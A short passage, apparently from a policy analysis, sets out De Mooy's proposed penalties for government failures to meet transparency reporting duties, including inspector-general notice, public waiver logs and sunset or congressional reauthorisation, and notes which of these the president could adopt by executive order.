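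De Mooy also wants consequences when the government fails to report, because she thinks a transparency duty without them is only a suggestion. The reviewing authority would first have to notify an inspector general or Congress and keep a public log of any waivers or extensions it received. If the lapses continued, the review scheme would expire or need fresh approval from Congress. The president could adopt the first two measures by amending his order, but he could remove them just as easily. He could not adopt the third, because Congress never authorised the framework and would have to pass a law authorising it before it could withdraw that approval.
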